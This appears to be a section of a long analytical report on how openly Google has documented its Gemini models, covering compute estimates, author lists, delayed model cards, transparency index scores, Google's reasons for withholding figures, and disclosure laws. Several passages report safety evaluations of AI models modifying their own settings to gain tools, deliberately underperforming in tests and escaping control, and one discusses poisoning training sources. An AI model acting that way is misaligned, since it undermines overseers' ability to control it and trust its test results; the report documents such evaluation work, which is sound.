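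Epoch estimated Gemini 1.5 Pro's training compute entirely from benchmark scores, putting it at about a third of Ultra's. This estimate can't establish that Google trained the model more efficiently, because a model with unusually good methods would appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch recognises this problem and therefore gives no number for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Scores also depend on training data, as HellaSwag showed, so undisclosed data can distort the compute estimate too.

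### The author lists

The author lists grew longer as the technical details shrank. The bibliography of *Gemini* lists 67 authors for the PaLM paper and 128 for the PaLM 2 report. The front page of *Gemini* lists only "Gemini Team, Google", but the names at the back fill nine pages.

Google sorted these names by role, in random order within each role. It defined leads as responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, core contributors as having a significant impact throughout, and contributors as "partially involved". The list also gives each lead's area and identifies three people who led the work on data, but the report does not include how much data they used.

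The list for Gemini 2.5, in 2025, was far longer. Edwards (2025), in *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers*, reported that the machine learning researcher David Ha had discovered that the initials of the first 43 authors spell "GEMINI MODELS CAN THINK AND GET BACK TO YOU IN A FLASH". Flash is the name of Google's faster line of Gemini models. Google evidently put these names first for their initials, whereas in many fields the first author is the person who did most of the work.

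Other papers have listed more than 3,295 authors. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154, and the same news story, also published as Ars Technica's *Why it takes 3,295 people to write one Google AI paper*, gives the record as 15,025, for a 2021 paper by two networks of surgical researchers. The Higgs paper also came from a huge engineering project. Its authors belonged to two collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, which had built separate detectors and measured the mass separately before combining their results. No single author could vouch for everything, but each team's measurement was a check on the other's. Nobody outside Google can repeat the training of Gemini or measure its size independently.

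There is a good case that long author lists give fair credit. The engineers who cut wasted training time to 3 percent contributed as much to Ultra as many of the researchers did, and a short list would have left most of them out. The Gemini 1.0 report sensibly defines roles that separate people who ran part of the project from people who helped for a while.

The lists are less useful for establishing responsibility. Someone who was "partially involved" can't be expected to answer for the search for leaked test data, and the address for questions about the 1.0 report is a shared mailbox. The later version of *Gemini* improves on this by thanking nine people for leading the report's preparation. One of them is Jack Rae, the first author of the Gopher report, which disclosed nearly everything the Gemini report leaves out. Sebastian Borgeaud, a leading author of both the Gopher and Chinchilla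 papers, was a co-lead for text. Because both had published such details before, their involvement suggests that the change came from company policy rather than different scientific habits. Google did not say who made that decision.

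## Gemini 2.5 Pro: the late model card and Google's stated reasons

Google released its first Gemini models in 2023 without a public model card and added one later. It did much the same in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. By then it had signed several public commitments to report on the safety of its models, so critics accused it of breaking promises as well as of secrecy. Google also gave its fullest explanation so far of why it withholds its models' size, training data and compute.

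### The release and the missing card

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" in late March 2025. On 9 April it had still published no model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, listed three sets of commitments that Google appeared to have violated:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.
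- After the G7 meeting in Hiroshima that October, it committed to a code of conduct that includes public reporting on a system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
- In Seoul in May 2024, it promised public transparency about its risk assessments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information too sensitive to justify the benefit. It also agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in those assessments.

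Google had told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". It did not answer when asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had examined the model.

Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The company promised a fuller technical report once the final version was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until the full launch.

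Google's reply is hard to accept for the weeks before the card appeared. The company had advertised that 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the White House commitment almost certainly covered it. Google can best argue that the commitments, as Fortune quotes them, set no deadline, and that a preview is not a final release. But Google was offering the preview widely to American college students, and people need a safety report most when they start using a model.

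None of the quoted commitments mentions parameter counts, training tokens or compute, so Google could have kept them all without publishing the figures missing from its reports since PaLM 2. The complaint about broken promises therefore concerns only safety results, and the Seoul exception for commercial information gives Google some justification for withholding those figures.

### What the June report added

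Google published the full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June, nearly three months after the first release. It contains most of the safety results critics had asked for in April.

Google tests its models against "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. It sets alert thresholds well below these levels so that it gets a warning before a model reaches one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the levels, but it crossed the alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks. It solved 6 of 12 challenges set at the level of an experienced security professional. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 to 50 attempts. Google said it would test cyber capabilities more often and speed up its precautions.

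In tests of AI research, the model's best attempts scored between 50 and 125 percent of the best expert solutions. Google also tested whether the model could work out its own circumstances and change them, for example by editing a settings file to give itself more tools. The model failed every attempt on 8 of the 11 challenges.

The report partly supports Bankston's suspicion about timing. Google ran these last tests on a version labelled 03-25, apparently the March release. The outside testers mainly tested a version labelled 05-06, apparently from May, and did not examine the final model. At least some of the testing therefore came after the public had access. Google says the testers of 2.5 Pro included civil society and commercial organisations but names none of them. It mentions "a government body" only in describing its general process, so Fortune's question about the government institutes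 still has no clear answer.

The hardware section again gives the most detail about training. Google used several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, spread across more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Previously, training could stop for ten minutes or more while Google's systems found healthy machines. With the new system, it paused for only tens of seconds, then continued on the remaining chips at about 97 percent of normal speed. Google also repeated about 0.25 percent of training steps because their results looked suspicious, and 6 percent of those repeats, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps, revealed a real hardware fault.

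Google gave the fraction of the training it repeated, but not the number of steps, the number of pods or the length of the run. The short section on data lists the same broad types as before and a cutoff date of January 2025, with no total for the amount of data. The report confirms that the models use a mixture-of-experts design but doesn't give the total number of parameters or the number used per token.

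Two other disclosures make outside estimates harder. Google trained the smaller models partly to imitate the predictions of a larger one, and the 6ND formula leaves out the compute needed to run that larger model. Google also used more compute than before for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. Producing the answers takes compute too, and Google did not say how much of the total went to this stage.

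### Google's scores in the Transparency Index

Google lost 6 points in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the average fell by far more.

| Edition | Google's model | Google | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PaLM 2 | 40 | 37 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 47 | 58 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 40.7 |

The index's method changed between editions, so comparisons within one year are safer. In 2025, Wan and colleagues placed Google in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36 points. IBM scored highest, with 95. OpenAI lost 14 points that year and Meta lost 29. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

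Google's weakest area was still disclosing what goes into a model, where it earned 8 of 34 points. It got credit for things like naming its web crawlers and describing its training stages, but none for saying how much data, compute, energy or money it had used.

### Google's reasons for withholding the figures

Google had to answer each question in writing. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), prints Google's answers beside the scorers' comments. Google's answers are more specific than anything it had said about PaLM 2.

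Google argued that competitors could learn how it builds its models from the number of computing operations "along with parameters", especially if they also had details of architecture and data. It added that "bad actors" could use the combination to work out further specifics, and that reverse engineering might then expose security vulnerabilities. It withheld the cost of training because disclosing it could reveal its research investments and product plans.

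The competitive argument has some merit. A rival that knew the training compute and the number of parameters used per token could calculate the number of training tokens, and so learn the ratio of tokens to parameters, which Google may have spent a great deal of money finding. The argument also fits a Financial Times report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun vetting research papers more strictly and delaying some on generative AI by six months.

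But under the index, developers need to report each figure to only one significant figure. If a developer reported 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 100 billion parameters per token, the true values could range from 4.5 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and from 95 to 150 billion parameters, which would put the token count between 50 and 96 trillion. A rival would get a rough idea of Google's approach but would still have to run its own experiments to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

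Google also objects mainly to publishing the figures together, so it could publish one, such as compute, and keep the others secret. It gave the index no reason for withholding the data size, writing only "We do not disclose this."

Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer all disclose how much data they used to train their models. Four of them release their main models for download, so they may have less to protect, but a model's weights don't reveal how many tokens it was trained on. Writer disclosed the figure while keeping its model closed, as Cohere had in 2023. These disclosures are weaker evidence about Google, because its closest rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, are not among the companies that made them.

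Google publishes parameter counts for Gemma, its family of downloadable models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4 lists models with "12B" and "31B" in their names, for 12 and 31 billion parameters. Another is called "26B A4B", for 26 billion parameters in total and about 4 billion used per token. Google clearly has no general objection to publishing such numbers, though it would gain nothing by keeping them secret for a model that people can download.

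The PaLM 2 leak is the closest thing to a test of the argument about combined figures, because it exposed the parameter and token counts together. Nobody appears to have documented any harm from it. If the figures had led to an attack on PaLM 2, somebody would probably have reported it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence against the security argument. It is much weaker evidence about competition, because a rival that saved money by using the figures would have no reason to announce it. The leak also did not reveal the architecture or data sources, which Google considers part of the danger.

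Google argues that a list of its training sources would help attackers poison them. An attacker who knows that a developer will collect text from a particular site can plant material there before the next collection. This concern is reasonable for small or obscure sources that Google plans to reuse, but less convincing for large public ones, because any attacker would already assume that Google trains on much of the public web. It does not apply to totals such as the number of tokens, which would not help an attacker poison the data.

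Google also called cumulative compute an "increasingly flawed proxy" for a model's capabilities or risks, because methods are becoming more efficient. Chinchilla showed that this is true, and it is a good reason not to judge a model's danger by compute alone. But the figure has other uses, and Google could publish it with a warning about its limits. Google told the index that it endorses an industry method for measuring compute, so difficulty of measurement does not explain why it withholds the figure.

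Google's reason for not disclosing energy use seems the weakest of those it gave. It said that precise and consistent measurements were not yet technically feasible, but the index accepts rough estimates, and DeepMind had published one for Gopher in 2021.

### The documents for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 3 Pro and its model card together in November 2025, which avoided another dispute about timing. Google DeepMind's eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes results for dangerous capabilities, and a separate safety report gives more detail. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, compared with 6 for 2.5 Pro. It solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish, and Google judged that it had still not reached a critical level.

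The card is also somewhat clearer about data sources. It lists public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, data from users of Google products, material Google acquires or produces in its business, and AI-generated text. In the 2025 index, Google had lost a point for a vaguer answer about its sources, because the words "for example" left it unclear whether the list was complete. The card gives less detail about hardware than the 2.5 report did, naming TPUs but not the type or number of chips. It doesn't give the parameter count, token count or amount of compute.

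Later model cards add little about design. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the architecture, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) refers them to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card.

Google was more cautious in releasing Gemini 4. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported on 30 September that Google was first giving the model to a small group of testers concerned with cyber defence. Google opened it to developers and consumers on 13 October, and the model card has the same date. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, runs to more than 90 pages. It has chapters on misuse, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and loss of control, and sections on outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. A chapter on safety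 measures includes a section of about a page on model training.

This is a great improvement on the six pages of April 2025, at least in quantity and timing. But in late October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced another model as Google's strongest, with leading cybersecurity capabilities, and Google released it on 10 November. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's dated list of these documents, had no separate entry for Carbon. Google may think the Argon documents cover it, since the company told Fortune in 2025 that it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Bankston warned at the time that this policy could leave later versions without their own results, even though they may behave quite differently.

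### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, turns part of the old voluntary commitments into law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to a November 2026 summary by the trade publication The Paypers. Neither law appears to require developers to publish parameter counts, training tokens or compute. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Google withholds that figure for Gemini, so outsiders cannot be sure which Gemini models the law covers.

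The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure about data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* explains that, under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The requirement applies to new models from 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025).

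Gemini 3 Pro had no such grace period. After its launch, the digital policy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that its model card described the data in far less detail than the Commission's template requires. The first version of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and a month before enforcement began.

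The summary gives little detail on how much data was used, partly because the Commission's template lets a developer choose among three ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. If the leak is right, PaLM 2 would fall in the middle range with GPT-3 and PaLM, although its dataset was 12 times the size of GPT-3's.

Google is responsible for the vagueness elsewhere. Developers are supposed to list the most relevant domain names in the template, but Google named none and wrote only that it had crawled public websites in the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It used the same sentence in its summary for Gemma 4. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled. The lab graded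 most summaries C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. It also criticised Google for issuing one summary for a whole family of models, whereas Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries that often showed important differences.

European regulators can ask for much more information than the public gets. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes a model's parameter count, information about the amount of training data, and the compute and energy used in training. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and the office must keep it confidential. Google should therefore have these figures for Gemini 3 Pro.
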